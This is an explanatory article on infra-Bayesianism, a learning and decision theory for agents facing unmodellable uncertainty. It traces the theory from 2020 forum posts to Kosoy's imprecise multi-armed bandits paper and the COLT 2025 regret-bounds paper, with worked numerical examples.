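# Infra-Bayesianism from forum posts to peer-reviewed papers

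## What infra-Bayesianism is and how it first appeared

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot exactly describe the world they act in. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy developed it and began publishing it in August 2020 in a series of long posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Much research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) first appears on these two linked discussion sites. In ordinary Bayesian theory, a hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may leave some of those probabilities open, and the agent judges each action by the lowest expected value consistent with the hypothesis.

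Infra-Bayesianism first appeared in forum posts, which don't have to be refereed. In 2025 and 2026, related results went through peer review three times, once at the Journal of Machine Learning Research and twice at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). Did peer review change how people check, cite or use this work? The published papers cover only part of what the posts cover, so readers need to know what the theory consists of to tell which part a referee reviewed or a citing author relied on.

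### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A learner starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment. Learning theorists call the problem realizable when the true environment is one of them. In a March 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Kosoy explained that there are theorems showing that a Bayesian learner's predictions converge to what actually happens when the problem is realizable. Without realizability, those theorems no longer apply. Some guarantees survive if the environment eventually settles into a stable statistical pattern, but Kosoy objected that a physical world that has fully settled has reached its heat death.

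A simple example shows how a Bayesian can go wrong. Suppose a gambler thinks a red slot machine is equally likely to pay 1 in 80% of rounds or in 20% of rounds, with every round independent of the others. The gambler also knows that a blue machine next to it pays 1 in half of all rounds. The red machine pays 800 times in the first 1,000 rounds, and then somebody unplugs it, so it pays nothing more. Each payout multiplied the odds in favour of "80%" by four, and each miss divided them by four, so the odds are now 4 to the power 600 against one. It takes 600 misses in a row to bring them back to even. Until then, the gambler keeps playing the red machine because it has the higher expected payout under these hypotheses, and misses about 300 payouts from the blue one. The gambler updates correctly, but neither hypothesis allows for the machine being unplugged.

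One could add that hypothesis, but the next surprise would require another. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the general symptoms as confidently wrong beliefs, unreliable decisions and unbounded losses. The argument that no list will ever be long enough is computational. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, write that a family of distributions that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the physical world is far more complex than the agent. Kosoy also pointed out on AXRP that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler than the agent, and none can perfectly model a world that contains that agent. Two agents that try to predict each other have the same problem,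 since in general they cannot both fit inside each other's hypotheses.

She described the problem as a dogma of Bayesian agents. All their hypotheses can be computed with few resources, so they assign probability one to the false claim that the world can be too.

Appel and Kosoy also criticize other ways to relax realizability. One is to accept an extra loss that grows with the distance between the truth and the nearest hypothesis. Such results usually need a hypothesis that is roughly right everywhere, but real approximations tend to be good in some regions and useless in others. Another is to let the environment change adversarially from one episode to the next. This often makes learning statistically intractable, and it still requires a simple description of what happens within each episode.

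### Hypotheses that leave something open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave others unspecified. Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits. A learner might suspect that every even-numbered bit is 0 but have no idea about the odd-numbered ones, which may follow a rule that no computer could work out. A Bayesian must put some distribution on the odd bits, whereas an infra-Bayesian can take as a single hypothesis the set of all distributions that give probability one to "the even bits are 0". Averaging over that set would be a mistake, because the result would be a single distribution that makes definite predictions about the odd bits.

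Sets of this kind are called credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and closed if it contains its limit points. When there are only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The agent does not consider any point in the interval more likely than another. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which one assigns no probabilities.

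To make decisions with a credal set, the agent needs a number for each option. Infra-Bayesianism uses the lower expectation, the smallest expected value over all distributions in the set. (This is also why convexity costs nothing. The expected value under a mixture never falls below the lowest value among its ingredients, so adding mixtures leaves the minimum where it was.)

An imprecise hypothesis is then a rule that assigns to each action a credal set over outcomes. Appel and Kosoy call such a hypothesis a "model" and describe it as robust or multivalued. Suppose an agent chooses between two slot-machine arms. Under its hypothesis, arm A pays 1 with a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5. The lower expectation is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent picks B. The highest lower expectation that any action achieves, here 0.5, is the maximin value of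 the hypothesis. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the interval would value A at 0.65 and pick A, and would earn more if the even spread described A well. The infra-Bayesian's choice guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.5 wherever in the interval A's probability lies.

That floor is the yardstick for learning. Regret, in this theory, is the number of rounds times the maximin value of the true hypothesis, minus the expected total reward, in the worst environment that the hypothesis permits:

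regret = max over permitted environments of (T × maximin value − expected total reward over T rounds)

Over 1,000 rounds of the example, the target is 500. An agent that always pulls B earns 500 on average, so its regret is 0. An agent that always pulls A earns 400 on average if the environment keeps A's average reward at 0.4, which is 100 short of the target. It might earn 900 in a different environment, but its regret is still 100 because regret is defined by the worst case.

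In a permitted environment, the probability for arm A may change from round to round and may depend on everything the agent has done so far, as long as it stays between 0.4 and 0.9. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives an equivalent description as a two-player zero-sum game. On each round the agent chooses an arm, and an adversary chooses a distribution from the set allowed for that arm. Regret measures the shortfall from the value of the game. If each set contains only one distribution, that value is the expected reward of the best arm, which is the usual target in bandit problems with fixed reward distributions.

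Researchers who study adversarial environments more often compare the agent with the best single action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that comparison because, in a known family of problems, regret measured this way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. This result does not apply to maximin regret.

With only one hypothesis, this approach would make an agent timid, but an agent normally has many, and several can be true at the same time. For example, besides the wide hypothesis above, the agent might have a narrow one under which arm A pays with probability 0.7 to 0.9 and arm B still pays with 0.5. If A's probability stays in that range, both hypotheses are true, and the narrow one has a maximin value of 0.7. Always pulling B then means regret of 200 over 1,000 rounds against the narrow hypothesis. An algorithm with low regret against every hypothesis therefore has to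 learn that A is good and exploit it. More generally, Appel and Kosoy state that such an algorithm earns on average at least about the maximin value of the most optimistic true hypothesis.

A full infra-Bayesian agent also has a prior, which assigns ordinary probabilities to its imprecise hypotheses. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages across them. With equal weight on the wide and the narrow hypothesis, arm A scores (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55 and arm B scores 0.5, so this agent pulls A, whereas the agent with only the wide hypothesis pulled B. Suppose it also gives some weight to the hypothesis that anything might happen, whatever it does. Under that hypothesis the lower expectation of both arms is 0, so both scores shrink by the same factor and the agent still pulls A. Hypotheses under which no action can improve the worst case therefore don't affect the decision.

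### What was already there in 2020

Most of the ingredients described so far are older than infra-Bayesianism, some by decades. The study of probability with sets of distributions is called imprecise probability, and such models have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. Aryal and colleagues credit the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose 1980 work helped establish sets of probability functions as a way to represent a state of belief, and the statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 theory of lower previsions (called lower expectations here) remains one of the standard foundations.

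Infra-Bayesianism also draws on research on robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent moves between states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In the robust version, which Aryal and colleagues trace to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, each step has a set of possible probabilities, and the agent prepares for the least favourable. Appel and Kosoy say their approach is based on these processes. They want an agent that learns directly from the real world, whereas the usual approach in that literature is to train the agent in a simulation and then allow for a margin of error around it. The usual approach assumes that the simulation is accurate enough and that the agent can model it exactly.

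Kosoy said on AXRP that when she had the idea for infra-Bayesianism, she had not read much about imprecise probability and had probably only heard of it vaguely. She described the main novelty as connecting it to reinforcement learning, along with some generalization. That seems fair. Readers who know Walley's work will recognize credal sets and maximin choice, but not the generalization, which came out of a problem with updating.

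### Why credal sets are not enough

Bayes' rule revises a distribution after an observation. With a credal set, the obvious move is to apply the rule to every member and carry on. This goes wrong, and Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), show how with a toy example. (Diffractor is Appel's forum name.)

An agent watches a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which one. In COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, while on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the agent compares plans. Always saying "tails" has an expected value of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst-case expected value is 0.5. Naming the side that came up has an expected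 value of 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Among plans that do not randomize, always saying "tails" has the highest worst-case expected value.

Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so updating each of them separately doesn't help the agent tell which one it is in. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent is indifferent, although it was not indifferent when it made its plan. Theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. The agent's later preferences disagree with its earlier ones, even though it has learned nothing that it hadn't already taken into account.

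The missing information is the reward from the branch that did not happen. Under "always tails", the tails branch was worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. When the agent adds these amounts back and weights the reward in the heads branch by its probability of one half, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails" as planned.

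As Kosoy acknowledged on AXRP, an agent could avoid the difficulty by fixing its entire policy in advance and never updating. If it does update, it must also remember, for each distribution in its set, the probability that distribution gave to the observations so far and the value it assigned to branches that those observations have ruled out.

### A-measures and the update rule

An a-measure (short for affine measure) is a distribution with those two memories attached. In the notation of Aryal and colleagues it is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale of zero or more, and b is an offset of zero or more. Writing μ(f) for the expected value of a reward function f under μ, the a-measure values f at

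λ · μ(f) + b

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets several conditions, and its lower expectation is again the smallest value that any member gives. The set must be non-empty, closed and convex, and it must meet a continuity condition. It must contain everything one could add without lowering any expectation, so that two sets that always give the same lower expectations count as the same belief. It must also be normalized, which means that a reward that is always 0 has lower expectation 0 and a reward that is always 1 has lower expectation 1. The posts also admit measures with negative parts if the offset is large enough to cover them, but these matter only in intermediate steps of the mathematics. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, apart from the additions that lower no expectation. Infradistributions therefore generalize credal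 sets, which themselves generalize probability distributions, according to *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in the mathematical wiki nLab.

The update has two steps. Let L equal 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on all others, and let g be the reward over whole histories. The raw update turns each a-measure

(λμ, b) into (λμL, b + λ · μ((1 − L)g))

The agent cuts each measure down to the histories that are still possible and moves the expected reward of the histories it has ruled out into that measure's offset. Then it renormalizes the whole set by subtracting one number from all the offsets and dividing everything by another.

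For example, an agent's set might contain two distributions, P and Q. P gives some event probability 0.5, and Q gives it 0.9. The reward is 1 whenever the event does not occur. The agent observes the event.

| Step | P (scale, offset) | Q (scale, offset) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Raw update | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Subtract 0.1 from each offset | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.9, 0) |
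| Divide everything by 0.9 | (0.56, 0.44) | (1, 0) |

The agent had a 0.5 chance of the sure reward of 1 under P and a 0.1 chance under Q, so the offsets in the raw update are 0.5 and 0.1. The lower expectation of "always 0" is then 0.1, the smaller offset. The lower expectation of "always 1" is 1, because scale and offset sum to 1 under both P and Q. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.9, the gap between the two expectations, restores the required values of 0 and 1.

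The effect shows when the agent must choose between a gamble and a safe option after the event has occurred. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.2 under P and 0.6 under Q, while the safe option has 0.5 under both. Judged from the start, a plan to gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 under P and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64 under Q, with a worst case of 0.6. A plan to play safe is worth 0.75 under P and 0.55 under Q, with a worst case of 0.55, so the agent plans to gamble. If it then updated P and Q separately and discarded everything else, it would compare a worst case of 0.2 for the gamble with 0.5 for the safe option and switch to playing safe. With the pairs in the last row of the table, the worst case is about 0.56 for the gamble and 0.5 for the safe option, so the agent follows its plan. The gamble looks bad under P, but under P the agent also had an even chance of collecting the full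 reward without facing the choice, and the offset counts that reward.

The agreement is no accident of these figures. After the raw update, an a-measure values a future reward f at λ · μ(Lf) + λ · μ((1 − L)g) + b. That is exactly what it gave, before the observation, to the whole plan of earning f if the event occurs and g if it does not. Every member of the set therefore values every continuation just as it did at the start, and the worst cases come out in the same order. Renormalizing subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, which cannot reorder anything. (If the divisor is zero, nothing the agent does can improve its worst case any more, and the update fails, much as Bayes' rule fails on an event of probability zero.)

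When the set holds only one distribution, the subtraction removes its offset and the division returns its scale to 1. This leaves Bayes' rule, so ordinary Bayesian updating is a special case. In the general case, an infra-Bayesian cannot update without g, which specifies what the branches ruled out by the observation would have been worth. Unlike a Bayesian's, its beliefs after an observation therefore depend on its goals and on what it had planned to do in those branches.

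Kosoy prefers a different description of the same objects, as functions that assign a value to each reward function. An ordinary distribution assigns expected values and is linear, meaning that the expected value of an average of two reward functions is the average of their expected values. An infradistribution only has to be monotonic (a larger reward never gets a smaller value) and concave (the value of an average is at least the average of the values). Kosoy noted on AXRP that economists already used such functions to model risk aversion. The two descriptions are equivalent, and the posts use whichever makes a proof shorter.

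### The posts of 2020 and after

The first post on infra-Bayesianism went up on 26 August 2020, after five months of joint work by Vanessa Kosoy and Appel, who posted as Diffractor. By their account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel fleshed out the proof sketches and wrote everything up. He had set out to briefly summarize her scattered earlier posts on "incomplete models", but found that the details did not work and ended up with a replacement for them. An earlier paper, *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, had shown that a predictor can learn partial regularities such as "every other bit is 0" without learning the rest of the sequence. In the new posts, Kosoy and Appel set out to do the same for an agent whose actions affect what it sees.

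They set three requirements for the mathematics. Updating should make sense and should preserve the agent's original plan. Two hypotheses that never lead to different behaviour should count as the same hypothesis. The theory should be able to express problems in which the environment responds to what the agent would do, as well as to what it does.

That last requirement reflects an ambition well beyond learning theory. The sequence's contents page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, presents the theory as a new approach to epistemology, decision theory and reinforcement learning, and as a way to implement updateless decision theory, the proposal that an agent should follow whichever policy would have looked best before it learned anything. It also lists, as more speculative, applications to interactions between several agents, to agents that are part of the world they model, and to agents that reason about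 themselves.

The counterfactual mugging thought experiment shows what updatelessness requires. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. But an agent that updates in the usual way after seeing heads refuses, because paying would now only lose it $100. Kosoy calls this the perfect example of naive updating conflicting with the original plan.

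Infra-Bayesianism needs a device called the Nirvana trick to represent a predictor. The trick replaces an environment that predicts the agent correctly with a set of environments, one for each possible prediction, and gives the agent an enormous or infinite reward if it ever acts against the prediction. An environment with a wrong prediction can then never be the worst case. The agent plans only for the worst case, so it behaves as if the predictor were right.

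Two further posts followed on 27 August. *Basic Inframeasure Theory* develops infradistributions and their counterparts to the standard tools of probability. *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* applies them to agents that act, works out the Nirvana trick in full, and gives first definitions of what it means for such an agent to learn. *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, which Vanessa and Diffractor called a grab-bag of results, continues the mathematics. *Inframeasures and Domain Theory* appeared in March 2021 and *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* in April. The contents page also lists *Infra-Miscellanea*, *Infra-Topology* and a set of exercises, which makes nine main posts. The proofs fill another fifteen instalments. Eight of those belong to *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, and their propositions are numbered up to 58.

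In a note later added to the first post, the authors warn that the notation is obsolete and that they did not write the sequence with teaching in mind, though it contains some results that exist nowhere else. They recommend that newcomers instead read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), another sequence of forum posts. Gelb mostly explains learning with credal sets and leaves general infradistributions aside to keep the mathematics simple.

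## The journal paper on bandits with partly unpredictable outcomes

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, which Kosoy published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2025, has the same title as her master's thesis. The part of infra-Bayesianism it covers also needs only credal sets. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses one of several actions in each round, and the same actions are available every round. (The name comes from slot machines, and researchers call the actions arms.) Because the agent has no changing state to track, this is a simple setting for studying whether, and how quickly, an agent can learn an imprecise hypothesis.

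A maximin value is of little use to an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, the forum post that announced the thesis, Kosoy wrote that the work made her more confident that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach. She thought the most interesting earlier regret analysis was the one by Tian and colleagues for games with states.

### Stochastic and adversarial bandits

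In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the agent does not know. A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), estimates each arm's reward as its average so far plus a bonus that shrinks with every pull of that arm, then pulls the arm with the highest estimate. That arm is either good or overestimated, and if it is overestimated, further pulls lower its estimate. With K arms and N rounds, regret grows at most like √(KN), up to a logarithmic factor. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as N grows, which is what learning means here.

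This guarantee is useless with infinitely many arms, unless the arms have something in common. In a linear bandit, D numbers describe each arm, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. Pulling one arm then gives information about the others. *Stochastic Linear Optimization under Bandit Feedback* (Dani, Hayes and Kakade, 2008) proved that regret of about D√N is achievable for any number of arms, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

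In each round of an adversarial bandit, an adversary sets the reward of every arm before the agent chooses. The agent tries to earn nearly as much as the best single arm would have earned in hindsight. Although the rewards can change between rounds, the known guarantees hold only if the number of arms is limited or the rewards depend on the arms in a regular way, such as linearly.

### The traffic-light example

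Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day, a problem that fits neither setting. Traffic depends on events around the city and on habits shaped by earlier timings, so no timing has a fixed reward distribution. There are infinitely many possible timings, and a small change in one may cause many drivers to switch roads, so the reward need not depend on the timing in any regular way.

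In the simplest version, the city has three roads. One runs from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another runs from the same neighbourhood to the cinema, and a third crosses both. An arm is a choice of four numbers, the red and green times at the two crossings. The outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting at red lights. Kosoy assumes that the expected number of trips on the crossing road is an unknown constant. The expected total number of leisure trips by residents is also constant, but they divide these trips unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, and may look at the light timings before deciding.

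A hypothesis in this example consists of two expected values, one for the crossing traffic and one for the leisure trips. The credal set contains every distribution over outcomes that has those expected values. Suppose they are 0.1 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the most traffic a road can have. If all lights are red for 30 seconds and green for 30 seconds, the total waiting time is 6 units, whether people go to the beach or to the cinema. Now suppose the city gives beach traffic 60 seconds of green and 20 of red, and leaves the other crossing unchanged. The total falls to 4.5 if everyone goes to the beach but rises to 7.5 if everyone goes to the cinema. The even timing has the better worst case, so the city should prefer it.

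The city still has to learn the two constants, because the best timing depends on them, but not how the leisure trips divide. In this setting, Kosoy requires the credal set to depend on the arm in a regular way, but the adversary's choice within that set can depend on the arm in any way. She describes the adversary as mainly a metaphor for whatever is too difficult to model.

In return, the agent must aim for a weaker target, the maximin value, which may be well below what the best timing would have earned on the days that actually occurred. The best choice in hindsight is not well defined either, because the adversary picks an outcome only for the arm that the agent pulls. The framework includes stochastic bandits as a special case, but not adversarial bandits.

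### The four assumptions

To prove anything about infinitely many arms, Kosoy has to restrict the hypotheses. She makes four assumptions:

1. A hypothesis constrains only the expected outcome of each arm. Any distribution with a permitted expected value belongs to the credal set. (An outcome can include extra quantities, such as the square of the reward, so hypotheses about variance can also qualify.)
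2. The constraints are linear equations, not inequalities. Geometrically, the permitted expected outcomes form a flat slice through the set of all outcomes.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes no faster than the outcome does. The outcome itself can still jump when the arm changes slightly, if that is how the adversary responds.
4. Each hypothesis corresponds to a list of numbers of fixed length, and these numbers enter the equations linearly. Every hypothesis imposes the same number of independent equations on every arm, and at least one possible outcome satisfies them.

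The traffic example meets all four. Its two equations fix the expected crossing traffic and the expected sum of the leisure trips.

The second assumption excludes some natural hypotheses. Suppose the agent observes only its reward, a number between −1 and 1. An equation can either fix the expected reward at one value, as in a stochastic bandit, or leave it unconstrained. A slot machine that pays with a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 fits neither case. This hardly matters with a few arms, because algorithms for adversarial bandits can handle such machines, but the article gives no guarantee for infinitely many arms.

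Kosoy reports that inequalities on the expected reward often led to poor regret bounds when she first tried them. She leaves the argument out of the article, but a theorem in her thesis shows a closely related obstacle. In the theorem, each arm is a direction in D-dimensional space, each outcome is a point in a ball of radius 1, and the reward measures how far the outcome lies in the direction of the arm. The hypothesis is an inequality which requires the expected outcome to lie at most 0.5 from the centre in some secret direction. The best arm points directly away from the secret direction and guarantees a reward of −0.5.

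If the agent tries an arm more than 60 degrees from the best one, the adversary can respond with the point directly opposite that arm, for a reward of −1. The agent then learns only that the best arm is not within 60 degrees of the one it tried, and the share of directions this rules out shrinks exponentially as D grows. Kosoy proves that regret in this family must grow at least as fast as N to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1). For D = 21 that is N to the power 0.9, which is close to the linear growth of an agent that never learns.

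This problem doesn't arise when the average outcome has to satisfy an equation. Each long run of pulls then confines the true hypothesis to a thin slab, and the learner can rule out every hypothesis outside it.

### How the algorithm works

Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise UCB". It keeps a confidence set, which contains the hypotheses that the agent has not yet ruled out, and works in cycles:

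1. At the start, the confidence set contains every hypothesis.
2. The agent finds the hypothesis in the set with the highest maximin value and selects the arm that achieves it.
3. It pulls this arm repeatedly and averages the outcomes. After each pull, it works out which parameter values would fit the average exactly, and measures how far from them the most distant hypothesis in the confidence set lies.
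4. It stops pulling when √τ times this distance reaches 2(D_Z + 1)η. Here τ is the number of pulls in the cycle, D_Z is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, and η is a constant that the agent chose beforehand.
5. It discards every hypothesis farther than η/√τ from an exact fit, and returns to step 2.

The agent pulls the same arm many times because a single outcome reveals little when the adversary can change the distribution in every round. Whatever the adversary does, the expected outcome in each round satisfies the true hypothesis's equations for that arm, so the average outcome over many pulls comes close to satisfying them. The agent does not stop until some hypothesis misses an exact fit by at least 2(D_Z + 1) times the cut-off, so each completed cycle narrows the confidence set by at least that factor (22 when D_Z = 10) in one direction.

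At first, the most optimistic hypothesis in the traffic example is that nobody drives. The city tries a timing, counts trips for a while, and rules out hypotheses far from the observed averages. It then plans for the lightest traffic that is still plausible and repeats the process. It uses the average total leisure traffic and ignores how the trips divided between the two roads.

Optimism works for much the same reason as in UCB. If the optimistic hypothesis permits the average outcome, the agent earns at least that hypothesis's maximin value, which is no lower than the true maximin value while the true hypothesis remains in the confidence set. If the hypothesis doesn't permit the average outcome, the agent may lose reward, but it gains evidence against the hypothesis. The agent may therefore keep acting on a false hypothesis indefinitely, but only as long as it earns at least the true maximin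 value.

### The regret bound

The main result, Theorem 2 of the article, is that for every hypothesis in the class and every permitted behaviour of the adversary, IUCB has expected regret of at most

Õ(R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C)

The symbol Õ means "up to constants and logarithmic factors". N is the number of rounds, D_W is the number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on an arm, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The second term grows at most logarithmically with N, so the first term dominates when N is large. Kosoy also proves a version that holds with high probability, not just on average.

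R measures how unevenly the equations respond to changes in the outcome. With only one equation per arm, it is the ratio of the strongest response to the weakest across all arms and hypotheses. If R is large, a small random deviation in the outcomes can look like a large error in the hypothesis, so the agent needs a wider margin before it discards a hypothesis. Multiplying an equation by a constant can change R without changing the problem, so one should choose the scaling that makes R smallest.

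S, which Kosoy calls a sine, measures the angle at which the flat slice of permitted expected outcomes meets the edge of the set of all outcomes. It equals 1 in the best case and approaches 0 when the slice barely grazes the edge. When S is near 0, the average outcome can lie very close to the plane that the equations describe, yet far from any possible outcome that satisfies them. For example, if the outcomes form a ball of radius 1 and the slice passes through the centre, S is 1. If the slice passes at a distance of 0.99 from the centre, her formula gives a lower bound on S of only about 0.14. When a hypothesis fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events, S is at least 1/k.

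Kosoy's proof tracks the confidence set as it shrinks. Kosoy first shows that the true hypothesis almost certainly stays in the set. Random deviations in the average outcome shrink like 1/√τ, and η is large enough to allow for them if the agent makes it proportional to R · D_W^(5/6) times the square root of a logarithm. The exponent 5/6 comes from a theorem by Giannopoulos, which Kosoy uses to compare an arbitrary way of measuring distance with a simpler one.

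As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the regret of a cycle is at most τ times the distance from the average outcome to the nearest outcome that the optimistic hypothesis permits. Before the stopping condition applies, that distance is at most about D_Z · η/(S√τ), so the regret of a cycle is at most about D_Z · η · √τ/S.

It remains to count the cycles. Kosoy shows that narrowing the confidence set this much in one direction removes at least 13.5% of its volume. The volume cannot keep falling at this rate unless the set becomes very thin in some direction. When that happens, she can ignore the thin direction and repeat the argument with one dimension fewer. This can happen at most D_Z times, and each time the number of cycles is at most about 7D_Z times a logarithm. (In some cycles the set is already so thin that they add very little regret, and she bounds those separately.)

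There are thus about D_Z² high-regret cycles, and their lengths τ add up to at most N. The sum of √τ over these cycles is largest when they are equally long, when it is about D_Z√N. Multiplying this by D_Z · η/S gives the theorem's main term. One factor of D_Z comes from the narrowing that the algorithm requires in each cycle, and the other comes from the number of cycles.

### What the bound is worth for one patient

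Kosoy gives a medical example whose parameters can all be worked out. Every month, a doctor chooses doses of several drugs for a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C. Earlier studies have shown how the probability of A depends on the doses, except for one unknown number that varies between patients. The probability of C depends on the doses in a similar way, but with a separate unknown number for each of the four combinations of A and B. Nobody understands B well enough to predict it, so the hypothesis places no constraint on its probability.

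This makes five unknown numbers. Each takes up two dimensions, because a fixed second coordinate is needed to make the equations linear, so D_Z = 10. Each also contributes one equation, so D_W = 5. S is 1, because at every step the hypothesis either fixes a probability completely or leaves it completely free. Kosoy's general bounds give R ≤ 12. The coefficient of √N is then

12 × 1 × 10² × 5^(5/6) ≈ 4,600

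If the best and worst months differ in reward by 1, regret over N months cannot exceed N, even for a doctor who learns nothing. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem gives a tighter bound only when 4,600√N is less than N, which takes about 21 million monthly rounds, or 1.75 million years.

Constants and logarithms make this worse. Kosoy's thesis includes a variant of the theorem with explicit constants for problems with finitely many outcomes. With the same values and the eight possible combinations of symptoms, this variant becomes informative only after trillions of rounds.

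IUCB might still treat the patient well, since algorithms often do much better than their worst-case bounds, but the article contains no experiments that would show whether it does. The theorem establishes that regret grows like √N, as it does for ordinary bandits, even though part of the outcome always stays unpredictable.

### How much room for improvement there is

Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of Kosoy's framework, so her theorem can be compared with the known optimum. For arms with D features, S is 1, R is at most 2, D_Z is D and D_W is 1, which gives regret of about D²√N. Dani, Hayes and Kakade achieve D√N, so with 100 features Kosoy's bound is weaker by a factor of about 100. She lists this gap as an open problem, and says in *linear infra bayesian bandits* that her later paper with Appel slightly improved the bound.

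The thesis also contains lower bounds, which show how much regret any algorithm must have on certain problems. They limit how far anyone could improve each factor in the theorem:

| Factor | Power in Theorem 2 | Power that the lower bounds require |
|---|---|---|
| D_Z | 2 | 1 |
| 1/S | 1 | about 1/2 |
| R | 1 | 1/3 |
| D_W | 5/6 | none known |

The lower bound of Dani and colleagues shows that D_Z is needed. Kosoy uses the example with the secret direction to show the same for S. In the exact version of that example, the hypotheses are equations in a space with one more dimension, and they turn into inequalities only in the limit as S goes to 0. For R, she constructs a two-dimensional problem in which one constant controls how unevenly the equations respond. If that constant grows like N to the power 1.5, every algorithm has regret proportional to N. These examples show that any bound of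 this type must include R and S, even though they look like by-products of the proof. It is unknown whether the bound must also include D_W.

O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2021), in *Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, studied repeated zero-sum games in which an agent sees its opponent's moves but does not know the payoffs in advance. These games are also a special case of Kosoy's setting, with the same definition of regret. Their bound grows like √N and depends on how many strategies each player has. Exp3, an older algorithm for adversarial bandits, has a better bound, which doesn't depend on the opponent's number of strategies, but O'Donoghue and colleagues found that it performed worse in experiments.

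Kosoy shows in the thesis that IUCB's regret in some of these games grows only like the logarithm of N, which is much better than √N. This requires that whenever a false hypothesis would lead the agent to a suboptimal arm, the outcomes it permits for that arm differ by a clear gap from those the true hypothesis permits. However, the logarithm's coefficient includes the number of entries in the payoff table to the power 17/3, divided by the size of the gap. For a game with three strategies on each side, that power is about 255,000 even before the division, so the advantage over Exp3 appears only in extremely long games.

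All these results are in terms of the number of rounds, not the time needed to compute each move. To find the optimistic hypothesis, the agent has to search through all remaining hypotheses, all arms for each hypothesis and all permitted outcomes for each arm. The stopping condition requires another search after every pull. In the patient example, a grid with 100 values for each of the five unknown numbers contains ten billion hypotheses, and the doctor has to consider every dose for each one. Kosoy leaves open when IUCB, or any other algorithm with low regret in this setting, can run efficiently.

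## The COLT 2025 paper on regret bounds for robust decision-making

Kosoy's IUCB algorithm only handles hypotheses that consist of linear equations. In their COLT 2025 paper, Appel and Kosoy consider imprecise hypotheses of any form. They define a number that measures how hard it is to learn a class of hypotheses, and present an algorithm whose regret depends on that number. They use this method to improve the best known regret bounds for two kinds of problem, one of which is the bandit problem from Kosoy's journal article. The paper takes up 83 pages of the proceedings, most of them proofs, and contains no experiments.

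### The protocol

In each of T rounds, the agent picks an action and sees an observation. The reward is a known function of the action and observation, with values between 0 and 1. As before, nature (the paper's name for whatever produces the observations) may draw the observation from any distribution in the credal set for the agent's action, and its choice of distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis is true if nature's distributions always lie in that hypothesis's credal sets.

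One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a robot that cooks and cleans around people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well. The people are harder to predict, and earlier encounters with the robot may change how they act, so the hypothesis gives only a set of distributions for their behavior.

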